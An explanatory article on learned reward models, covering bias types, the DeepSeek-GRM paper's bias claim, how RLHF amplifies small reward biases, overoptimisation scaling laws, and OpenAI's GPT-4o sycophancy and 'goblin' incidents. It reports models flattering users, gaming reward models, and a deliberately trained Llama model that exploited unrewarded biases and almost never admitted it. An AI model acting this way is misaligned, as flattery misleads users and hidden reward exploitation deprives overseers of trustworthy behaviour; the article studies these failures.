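# Bias and reward hacking in learned reward models, and whether generalist reward models avoid severe biases

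## Reward models and the two meanings of bias

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and scores the response in place of a human judge. Developers of large language models use reward models because a language model in training produces far more responses than people could read. The developers want good responses, and how good a response actually is is usually called the true reward. The training procedure only has access to the reward model's score, called the proxy reward. When the two differ, training can raise the proxy reward without improving the responses, or while making them worse, which is called reward hacking.

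Reward models make some systematic errors, which the literature calls biases. The word covers at least two different faults, and the difference matters for a claim about DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model for questions of any kind. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (April 2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Tsinghua University introduced the model and reported that it outperformed existing methods "without severe biases".

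### From preference pairs to a score

Developers train most reward models as part of a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a language model that can already hold a conversation, collect prompts, have the model write two or more responses to each, and ask people which response is better. Each comparison produces a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) note in *REWARDBENCH 2* that the ranking can also come from a check against a known answer or from another language model's judgment.

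The reward model itself is usually a language model with a changed last layer. In place of the part that picks the next word, engineers put one that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the whole so that chosen responses get higher numbers than rejected ones. The link between numbers and preferences is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

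Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two responses, and r is the score. The left side is the probability that a judge prefers the first response to the second. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 62% if the first response scores 0.5 higher, and to 88% if it scores 2 higher. The training loss on each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is 0.47 when the chosen response scores 0.5 higher than the rejected one and 0.97 when it scores 0.5 lower.

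The formula uses only differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the probabilities, so a score of 4.5 means nothing on its own. The label also records only which response won, not why. If the winners in the data tend to be longer, the model can lower its loss by scoring longer responses higher, and nothing in the training procedure prevents this. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that longer responses are systematically over-represented among the chosen ones in preference datasets.

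A trained reward model is used mainly for reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, the language model (now called the policy) generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Training usually includes a KL penalty, with strength β, that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the policy. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

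### Scores, critiques and verdicts

The model described so far is a scalar reward model, which outputs only a number. A generative reward model writes a judgement in words, and a simple program extracts the score or verdict from the text. A semi-scalar model writes a critique and also outputs a number. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, uses the same division as the DeepSeek paper.

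Independently of this distinction, scoring can be pointwise or pairwise. Pointwise scoring gives each response its own score, while pairwise scoring gives one verdict on which response is better. The table shows what each combination might output for the same two responses. The scalar and generative entries in the pointwise column come from a real case in the DeepSeek paper, and the others are made up to match.

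| | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 0.47 and 0.32 | +0.15 (positive, so the first response wins) |
| Semi-scalar | a critique of each response, then 0.47 and 0.32 | a written comparison, with a probability of 0.54 on the word "first" |
| Generative | a critique that ends in "8, 9" | a critique that ends in "Response 2 is better" |

In the real case, a user asks for a review of a behavioural neuroscience course, with explanations in analogies or metaphors. DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, a scalar model trained for comparison, scored the two responses 0.4665 and 0.3209. The generative model, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, first wrote out four weighted criteria (30% each for the depth of the analogies and for coverage, 20% each for clarity and for appeal), then compared the responses in a few sentences and scored them 8 and 9. The benchmark's label favours the second response, so only the generative model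 ranked the pair correctly. Liu, Wang and colleagues offer the case as a sign that a scalar model can be "hacked or biased". It is weak evidence for that, because they picked the example and the scalar model's gap of 0.15 amounts to only a 54% probability that the first response is better.

Wu defines pointwise scoring as scoring each response independently. The DeepSeek-GRM paper calls its model pointwise because it gives every response its own score, but the model reads all the responses together before it writes. The 8 in the example may therefore depend on the other responses.

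DeepSeek-GRM is also a generalist reward model, intended for any domain and for one, two or many responses at a time. For some mathematics and programming tasks, a developer can check the answer by rule instead of using a learned reward model. Most requests, such as advice or a summary, have no reference answer, so the reward model has to score responses without one. Generative models suit this range of tasks because text can hold scores for any number of responses, and because repeated runs give different critiques whose scores can be pooled. But they are much slower than scalar models of the same size.

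### How a benchmark grades a reward model

A reward-model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts, each with responses whose order of quality someone has already settled. The reward model scores the responses, and its accuracy is the share of prompts on which the labelled better response comes out on top:

accuracy = (prompts where r(x, chosen) > r(x, rejected)) / (all prompts)

A reward model that guesses between two responses is right 50% of the time. The benchmark by Malik and colleagues mostly sets one right response against three wrong ones, which lowers the guessing rate to 25% and makes it easier to tell a good model from a lucky one. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and its overall score is the unweighted average of the domain scores.

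This kind of accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 3. It also holds only for the responses on the list. That list is an audit distribution, the fixed set of prompts and responses used to test the reward model, and a policy in training may write responses unlike those in it.

### Domain bias and surface-feature bias

Domain bias is uneven accuracy across kinds of task. For example, a reward model might be strong on mathematics and near chance on safety. Splitting the accuracy score by subject reveals these differences. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model in the main table of Malik and colleagues, averages 84.1%, but its scores range from 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers to 66.3% at checking precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Much of that gap reflects how hard the task is, since 66.3% is also the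 best result of any model in the table on that domain. To fairly conclude that a model has domain bias, one has to compare it with other models on the same items.

Surface-feature bias is a change in score caused by an attribute such as length or tone when quality stays the same. Measuring accuracy separately for each subject does not reveal it. The direct test is to change only that attribute in a response and score both versions. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes such pairs, for example a concise answer and the same answer padded with redundant phrases.

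Among the many attributes suspected of biasing reward models, *BiasReducer* (2026) names length, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with or deferring to the user. A program can count some of these. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters and formatting by the number of paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. Sycophancy can't be counted this way, since someone has to judge whether the response agrees with the user because the user is right.

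Not every effect of an attribute on the reward is a fault, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it is longer. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) therefore asks only that length make no difference to the reward when correctness is held fixed, so that wordiness alone never puts a wrong answer ahead of a right one. For expressions of doubt, the paper gives a full ranking. A reward model that is competent at the task should score a plain correct answer at least as high as a hedged correct one, the hedged correct one at least as high as a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong answer lowest.

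In *RM-BENCH*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B, for example, three one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which names quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the sentence wrong, but it still scored 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66. Best-of-n over these three would therefore return the longest one, which is false.

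Two hypothetical reward models each have only one of the two faults. Model A estimates quality equally well in every domain, but it adds 0.5 to the score of any response that opens with a compliment to the user. Compliments don't affect model B's scores, and it estimates quality very well in every domain except safety, where its scores are close to random.

| Invented model | Maths | Code | Chat | Safety | Effect of adding a compliment |
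|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | +0.5 |
| B | 95% | 93% | 90% | 52% | 0 |

Suppose that in each benchmark pair either both responses open with a compliment or neither does. The bonus then cancels in every comparison, so A's accuracy is the same as it would be without the bonus, and A's makers could truthfully report that it has no domain bias. But if someone trains a policy with A, every response the policy writes, on calculus or on poisons, gains half a point from a compliment, with no extra effort or loss of accuracy. Best-of-n favors compliments more strongly than the 62% from the Bradley-Terry formula suggests, because it always picks the response with the top score. Among responses that A otherwise scores equally, it always picks one with a compliment.

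Real benchmarks rarely balance their pairs so neatly. If the better responses also happen to carry the favoured feature more often, the bias raises accuracy and passes for skill. Liu, Yao and colleagues built their benchmark to expose this. They prepared correct and incorrect responses in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type) and compared them across styles. In their "easy" comparisons the correct response has the more elaborate style, and in the "hard" ones the incorrect response has it. The results for nearly 40 reward models, all from 2024 or earlier, put both kinds of bias side by side:

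| Reward model | Lowest domain | Highest domain | Easy | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 54.5% (code) | 95.7% (safety) | 89.0% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| BTRM_Qwen2_7b_0613 | 54.3% (code) | 87.3% (safety) | 90.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct-v1.0 | 49.6% (code) | 78.9% (safety) | 57.5% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

The first model had the highest average of all, but its accuracy fell below chance when style pointed to the wrong response. The other two models' averages differ by a tenth of a point, yet one is strongly biased towards elaborate responses and the other somewhat biased towards plain ones. Neither the averages nor the domain scores show these biases.

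Surface-feature bias may also show up as domain bias when it misleads a model more in one subject than in another. The Skywork model scored only 28.4% on the hard mathematics comparisons, far worse than guessing, so part of its apparent weakness at mathematics is a bias towards elaborate formatting. If surface features mislead a model equally in every subject, as with model A, the domain scores stay level and don't reveal the bias.

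### The wording of the DeepSeek-GRM claim

Liu, Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that DeepSeek-GRM outperforms existing methods and models on various benchmarks "without severe biases". In the introduction, they make nearly the same statement but write "without severe domain biases", which is a much narrower claim.

The rest of the paper mostly uses "bias" in the narrow sense. In its results section, the paper calls scalar and semi-scalar models biased because they do well on tasks with checkable answers but fall behind on other benchmarks. The training appendix uses the word in the same way. It reports that when DeepSeek-GRM was trained with too weak a KL penalty, the model tended to collapse on a few benchmark subsets, such as the chat questions of one benchmark, and showed "biases towards some other domains". The researchers used a stronger penalty to fix this.

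They sometimes use "bias" in other senses. They shuffle the order of responses to avoid "positional biases", which are superficial, and their ethics statement warns that toxic training data could amplify biases, presumably social ones. But they judge DeepSeek-GRM to be less biased than its rivals by comparing results across benchmarks and domains. They set no threshold for calling a bias severe.

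Someone who wants a reward model for training a policy and reads only the abstract could easily assume the claim covers length, flattery and confident tone, the features a policy can change with the least effort. Readers can check the narrow claim domain by domain in the published accuracy tables. The paper doesn't directly test the broad claim that DeepSeek-GRM's scores stay the same when only the surface features of a response change.

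## How training turns a small reward bias into a large change in behaviour

A reward model learns its surface-feature biases from preference pairs. Sometimes the annotators like the feature itself. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites an analysis by Sharma and colleagues in which annotators tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. In other cases the annotators care only about quality, but the better responses happen to be longer or more neatly formatted. The labels look the same in both cases, so the data don't determine whether the reward model should learn the quality or the feature.

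In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a case in which preference data became biased through no fault of the annotator. They trained a language model to answer prompts containing the phrase "can you" with either a good response that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't. OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 acted as the annotator and ranked the responses by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the preference pairs, the chosen response contained "AI" and the rejected one did not, while the reverse happened in 0.12%. People who labelled the responses in a separate survey produced a similar imbalance, 36% to 1.3%.

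Given pairs with nearly the same content, GPT-4.1 preferred the version without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings scored the version with "AI" higher in 76.9% of such pairs, and the average gap was 0.61 points.

Correlations in ordinary preference data are weaker, but even a weak one can be enough to bias a reward model. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined three preference datasets in *A Long Way to Go* and found that the longer response was preferred only slightly more often than the shorter one. Yet on WebGPT, a dataset of human comparisons of long answers to questions, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, and its accuracy was only 61.5%.

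The researchers then trained a language model against each reward model with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. On WebGPT, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). To isolate the effect of length, they sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards before and after training within each bin. Only 2% of the total gain in reward remained after this correction, and the other 98% came from the shift to longer responses. Length explained less of the gain on a set of synthetic dialogues, where 27% remained, and on technical questions, where 53% remained.

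In a further experiment, the policy was trained without a reward model and rewarded only for getting close to a target length. On WebGPT, language models acting as annotators preferred its responses to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. The annotators may have favoured length, but that can't be the whole explanation, because picking the longest of eight responses gave even longer text and won only 48% of the time.

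### From half a point to 94% of responses

A short derivation shows how much a bias can grow in training. For a given prompt x, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the policy before training, and E is the average over responses y drawn from π. The KL divergence is the average, over the same responses, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when training has changed nothing, and its unit is the nat. Now define a new policy by reweighting the old one:

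π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same. The best policy is therefore π*, which multiplies each response's old probability by exp(reward/β), up to the common factor Z(x).

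Suppose 10% of a policy's responses to some prompt flatter the user. They are no better than the others, but the reward model scores them 0.5 higher. The odds of a flattering response start at 1 to 9. With β = 0.1, training multiplies these odds by exp(0.5/0.1) = e⁵, or about 148. The new odds are 148 to 9, so about 94% of the responses now flatter the user.

| KL penalty β | Odds multiplied by | Flattering responses after training |
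|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 58% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 94% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 99.96% |

A reward gap of 0.5 corresponds to a 62% preference under the Bradley-Terry formula, or odds of about 1.65 to 1. Training raises those odds to the power of 1/β. At β = 0.1, this has the same effect as applying the judge's mild preference ten times.

In this example the average proxy reward rises by 0.42 points. The KL divergence is 1.96 nats, so the penalty subtracts only 0.20 points, and the training objective still increases. The true reward doesn't change.

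A β of 0.1 is not unusually low. Singhal and colleagues used 0.04 as their standard setting and 0.12 as a strong penalty. But values from different projects aren't directly comparable, because doubling all of a reward model's scores has the same effect as halving β.

The same arithmetic makes RLHF useful. If the responses scored 0.5 higher because they really were better, their share would also rise from 10% to 94%. The formula uses only the score to compare responses, so it amplifies a real improvement and a bias by the same factor.

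The calculation can be extended to cases where responses of one type have different scores. Shapira and colleagues prove that the change in any behaviour depends on its covariance with exp(r/β) across the starting policy's responses. (Their β is the 1/β used here.) For a behaviour that a response either has or lacks, this means comparing the average of exp(r/β) between responses with and without it. If the scores in both groups have the same spread and one group sits 0.5 higher, the factor is still 148.

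If rewards vary more within one group of responses than another, the strength of the penalty, β, can determine which group becomes more common. Suppose responses that agree with a user's mistake always score 1, while responses that correct it score 3 one time in a hundred and 0 otherwise. At β = 1, the average of exp(r/β) is 2.7 for agreement and 1.2 for correction, so agreement becomes more common. At β = 0.25, the averages are about 55 and 1,630, so correction becomes more common because of the few responses that score 3. The gap between two groups' average rewards therefore reliably predicts the direction of the change only under weak optimisation (large β).

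Because of covariance, a feature can also become more common under a reward model that has no bias towards it. Hahm and colleagues tested this with other developers' reward models that did not favour the word "AI". Best-of-n still selected more responses containing the word as n grew, because this policy's good responses were the ones that contained it. When the researchers made responses with and without the word equally good, the increase disappeared. So a policy becoming wordier during training doesn't by itself prove that its reward model is biased towards length.

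The formula describes an ideal end point. Real training runs stop earlier, and a neural network can't adjust the probability of every response separately. The formula also multiplies the starting share of flattering responses, so if the policy never flatters anyone, that share stays at zero.

### Overoptimisation

In the flattery example the true reward stays level. More often it rises at first, because most reward models track quality to some degree, and later falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this curve at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimised policies against the smaller models. Then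 they scored the resulting responses with the large model.

They expressed the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and found that two formulas fitted the gold reward R:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model's size and training data. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β is unrelated to the KL penalty.) The constant a sets how fast the gold reward climbs, and b sets how soon it starts to fall. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b). Under the formula, it returns to its starting value at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times what it was at the peak.

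The KL divergence of best-of-n depends only on the number of samples:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 0.19 nats for n = 2, 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. The flattery example, at 1.96 nats, is about as far from the starting policy as best-of-18. Because the divergence grows with the logarithm of n, reaching much higher values takes a very large number of samples. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

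In the keyword experiment by Hahm and colleagues, best-of-16 raised the share of responses containing "AI" from 20% to 60%, and PPO training raised it to almost 100%. But the two methods can't be compared by KL divergence alone, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain in gold reward and for the same amount of overoptimisation.

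Larger reward models and more preference data gave better gold rewards, but a stronger KL penalty did not. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, where the gold reward was the same as that of an unpenalised run at the same divergence. It therefore acted like stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall, so their reward models must have had errors other than normally distributed random noise. If the proxy reward were the true reward plus such noise, and the true reward were also normally distributed, picking responses with a high proxy reward would partly select for noise. The true reward would then rise more slowly than the proxy, but it would never fall. If the noise and the true reward varied equally, the true reward would rise by half as much as the proxy on average.

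*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), attributes this to strong optimisation, which moves the policy towards responses that were rare in the reward model's training data. Surface features dominate the scores of those responses. The responses a policy writes after optimisation (the policy-induced distribution) can differ from those used to test the reward model (the audit distribution), so high benchmark accuracy doesn't rule out a later fall in the true reward.

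Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold reward. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the result doesn't single out one formula, but it suggests that the problem persists without a separate reward model. Smaller models and models with a tighter KL budget also relied more on simple features such as length, so a tight budget limits how far a policy moves without ensuring that it moves towards quality.

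Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of the true reward among responses, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The square root arises because the best of n draws from a normal distribution lies about σ·√(2·log n) above the mean, and choosing it uses about log n nats of KL divergence. The gain can therefore grow with the square root of the KL divergence until the comparisons no longer hold enough information to tell good responses from very good ones. On this account, ten times as much preference data justifies only about 2.3 more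 nats of divergence.

The claim about data was tested with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward that each proxy reached followed the square root of log M, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99. For the smallest proxies, log M without the square root fitted equally well. The tests used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates π*. They did not use human labels or train a policy.

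The theory also assumes that the labels follow the true reward apart from random noise, so it is a poor guide to biases that annotators share. If annotators prefer flattery 62% of the time, more comparisons only make the reward model's estimate of that 62% more precise.

### Reward tilt towards agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested whether a gap in reward predicts how sycophancy changes. In some of their prompts, the user asks a factual question and adds a wrong belief. For example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, then says, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In other prompts, the user challenges a correct answer and asks whether the model is sure.

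For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to correct it. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored all 128. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score, which the paper calls a positive reward tilt. This proportion was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size.

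The researchers then applied best-of-n to responses from a different language model, this time without the two instructions. As n grew, the selected response agreed with the user's mistake more often on prompts with a positive tilt and less often on the others. The same reward model made the policy more truthful on most questions and more sycophantic on a large minority. An average over all the prompts could easily have hidden that minority.

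This is good evidence that the direction of the bias matters, but weaker evidence that agreement itself causes the bias. The two instructions probably also changed the tone of the responses, and the researchers didn't control for length or warmth. The reward models may have given higher scores to an encouraging style that tends to come with agreement. The outcome for the user is the same either way, because more of the selected responses endorse the mistake, but a developer would need to know which feature to correct. The reward models are also small compared with deployed systems.

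The paper also shows that whether annotator bias produces a tilt depends on the average log-odds of annotators' choices, not on whether they choose the agreeing response more than half the time. A few agreeing responses that almost always lose can therefore outweigh many that win slightly more often than they lose. Suppose 90% of the agreeing responses each have a 60% chance of beating a correction, and the remaining 10% each have a 1% chance. Agreement then wins 54% of the comparisons, but the average log-odds are slightly negative (−0.09), and a reward model that fits these preferences exactly will score corrections higher on average.

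Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. Someone who holds a mistaken belief is likely to reward a response that shares it, while an independent annotator may know the belief is wrong. Chatbot feedback buttons collect judgements from the person who wrote the prompt.

### Sycophancy and goblins in ChatGPT

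On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday.

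OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, each with its own weight. The GPT-4o update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. The company believes that the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings probably made the shift larger because they sometimes favour agreeable responses. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback.

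The formula for π* shows how one added signal could have this effect. If a primary signal lowers the score of flattering responses by 0.4, training on it alone at β = 0.1 cuts those responses from 10% of outputs to 0.2%. If a second signal raises their score by 0.6, the net effect is +0.2, and their share rises to 45% instead. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real ones. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the ratings.

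OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tested the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. The user test was also a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward signal.

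In the second, much odder case, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures more and more often in their metaphors, beginning with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that release. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere.

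OpenAI traced the habit to the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style. It checked the signal by comparing scores for responses to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, responses with those words scored higher overall. This is more direct evidence than OpenAI gave for GPT-4o, although responses to the same task can still differ in other ways.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But during training the creature words also became more common without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. The formula for π* can't explain this, because it treats every prompt separately. In practice all prompts share the same network, so a habit that earns reward in one setting can appear in others. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which a model's responses become training examples for later fine-tuning.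 It found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. This later model never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had retired the personality and removed the reward signal by then, but it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model to exploit reward-model biases, as a test case for methods of finding hidden objectives. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the exercise with the openly available Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for responses that recommend films or write whole numbers with a decimal point. They then used DPO to favour responses that exploited these biases, but left five biases out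 of this second stage. The model went on to exploit those five as well, and after further training it almost never admitted what it was doing. The experiment shows that rewarding a model for exploiting some biases can teach it to exploit others described in its training documents, even if training never rewarded those. It doesn't show that a policy would discover such biases by itself, because the documents had already described all 52.

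## How a generalist reward model produces its scores

A scalar reward model turns a response into a number in one step, so any learned preference for length or agreement directly affects that number. DeepSeek-GRM generates criteria and a critique before it generates scores. These extra steps give developers more places to correct a bias, but a bias can also enter at each of them.

### From a query to scores

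DeepSeek-GRM is a language model that receives its task as a written prompt. The default prompt used by Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek contains the conversation, all the responses, and four general criteria: instruction adherence, usefulness, level of detail and relevance. For each criterion, it describes what earns 9–10 points, 6–8, 3–5 or 1–2. Following the prompt's instructions, the model first writes principles, which are further criteria suited to the query, each with a percentage weight. It then writes a critique comparing the responses. Finally, it gives each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10, in a marked box that a program can find.

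In symbols, for a query x and responses y₁ to yₙ:

principles p ~ p_θ(x, y₁, …, yₙ)

critique C ~ r_θ(x, y₁, …, yₙ, p)

scores S₁, …, Sₙ = extract(C)

Both steps share the parameters θ because the same network writes the principles and the critique. The sign ~ means that the text is sampled, so a second run may produce different principles and scores. The extraction step only copies the final numbers. No program computes a weighted sum from the percentages, so the weights affect the scores only through what the model writes afterwards. Liu and colleagues checked a sample of errors by hand and found that the principles were usually sound but that the weights sometimes led to a wrong result.

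Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a runny yolk. Response A recommends six minutes in boiling water, then cold water. Response B has four paragraphs about pans, altitude and freshness, and recommends twelve minutes, which gives a hard yolk. Response C says it depends on taste. DeepSeek-GRM might write the principles "correct time (50%), clear steps (30%), useful background (20%)". It might then write in its critique that A is right but brief, B is thorough but would overcook the yolk, and C doesn't answer the question, and score them 8, 5 and 2. Another run might start with "thoroughness (40%)" and score them 6, 8 and 2, and its critique could sound just as sensible.

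*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) distinguishes fixed lists of criteria from lists written for a single query. DeepSeek-GRM uses both. Under one of its fixed criteria, "Level of Detail", a response with "only a simple conclusion without an explanation" earns 1 or 2 points, the lowest band. Response A comes close to that description, although a six-word answer may be all the user wants. Detail is often useful, but it tends to make responses longer, and the default prompt instructs the model to consider it for every query. Liu and colleagues report no test of the prompt without this criterion.

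### Self-Principled Critique Tuning

Asking a model to write its own principles isn't enough to improve its scores. In a preliminary experiment, Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write principles for two sets of benchmark questions, and its accuracy barely changed. When they kept only the principles that had led to correct scores, GPT-4o gained about 1.5 points on each set, and Google's Gemma-2-27B gained 9 points on one set and 1 on the other. The choice of principles can therefore change the verdict, but the experiment doesn't show how well a model could choose them by itself, because the researchers used the answer labels to do so.

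Self-Principled Critique Tuning (SPCT) trains a model to write better principles and critiques. It has two stages, and for DeepSeek-GRM-27B it starts from Gemma-2-27B.

In the first stage, rejective fine-tuning, the model learns the format from examples. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, made three attempts at writing principles, a critique and scores for each item in a preference dataset. The researchers discarded every attempt that didn't give the highest score to the response labelled best. If all three attempts were correct, they dropped the item as too easy.

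The model failed some items on all three attempts, so the researchers added hinted sampling, in which the prompt reveals which response is best and the model makes one attempt. They rejected a hinted attempt only if its scores were wrong. Hints produce more usable examples, but a model that already knows the answer has less need to examine the responses. Liu and colleagues observed that the model sometimes took shortcuts in hinted critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. Training on such critiques could teach a model to justify a verdict instead of working one out. When the researchers removed each kind of example in turn, they also found that the hinted examples contributed less to accuracy than the unhinted ones.

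Gemma-2-27B then learned to imitate the 186,000 examples that survived, along with about 1.07 million general instruction examples.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. Here the reward model itself is the model in training, and a simple rule supplies its reward:

reward = +1 if the labelled best response has the highest score, with no tie; otherwise −1

For an item with a single response, the model must instead output 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is incorrect. DeepSeek-GRM writes four outputs per item, and the training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the average reward of the four from each output's reward and divides the result by their standard deviation. If three outputs are right (reward +1) and one is wrong (reward −1), the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each right output gets a signal of +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. If all four are right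 or all four are wrong, the differences are zero and the item provides no training signal. This stage used the 237,000 items left after the researchers removed those that a smaller DeepSeek model solved in all three attempts.

The rule bases the reward on the scores alone, regardless of the critique. If the labelled best response is also the longest, a critique that favours it for its length receives the same +1 as one that favours it for its real merits. Scalar reward models have the same weakness.

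The choice of training pairs therefore matters a great deal. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-GRM on mathematics problems, several general preference datasets, and OffsetBias, a set of preference pairs built to counter the biases of models that act as judges. They relabelled part of UltraFeedback, one of the general datasets, because of quality problems. Their published ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time) all keep OffsetBias, so its effect on DeepSeek-GRM is unknown.

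One failure case that Liu and colleagues publish shows how much depends on the labels. A user complains that the "real time" cryptocurrency prices in an earlier answer are wrong. The first response admits that it has no live data and explains where to find some. The second offers a table of "updated real-time prices". DeepSeek-GRM gave the first response 7 and the second 5, but the benchmark label favours the second. Liu and colleagues count this as an error and attribute it to the model's inability to check real-time data. But if the second response made up its prices, the first was better, and training on a label like this would give a reward of −1 to every output that scored the honest response higher.

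### Four measures against bias

Besides OffsetBias, the design includes a stronger KL penalty, shuffled responses, voting, and a second model that filters the votes. Liu and colleagues connect these four measures with avoiding biased or low-quality judgements.

The KL penalty applies during the reinforcement learning stage. The researchers tried β = 0, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.08 and chose 0.08 as the most stable. That was also the largest value they tried, so a larger one might have worked better. The penalty is not specific to length or flattery. If the fine-tuned model already favours long responses, a stronger penalty helps preserve that preference.

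Shuffling counters positional bias, the tendency to favour a response because of its position in the prompt. If the response shown first always gets 0.5 extra points, this can decide the result of a single run. Over many runs in random order, each response comes first about equally often, so the bonuses nearly cancel.

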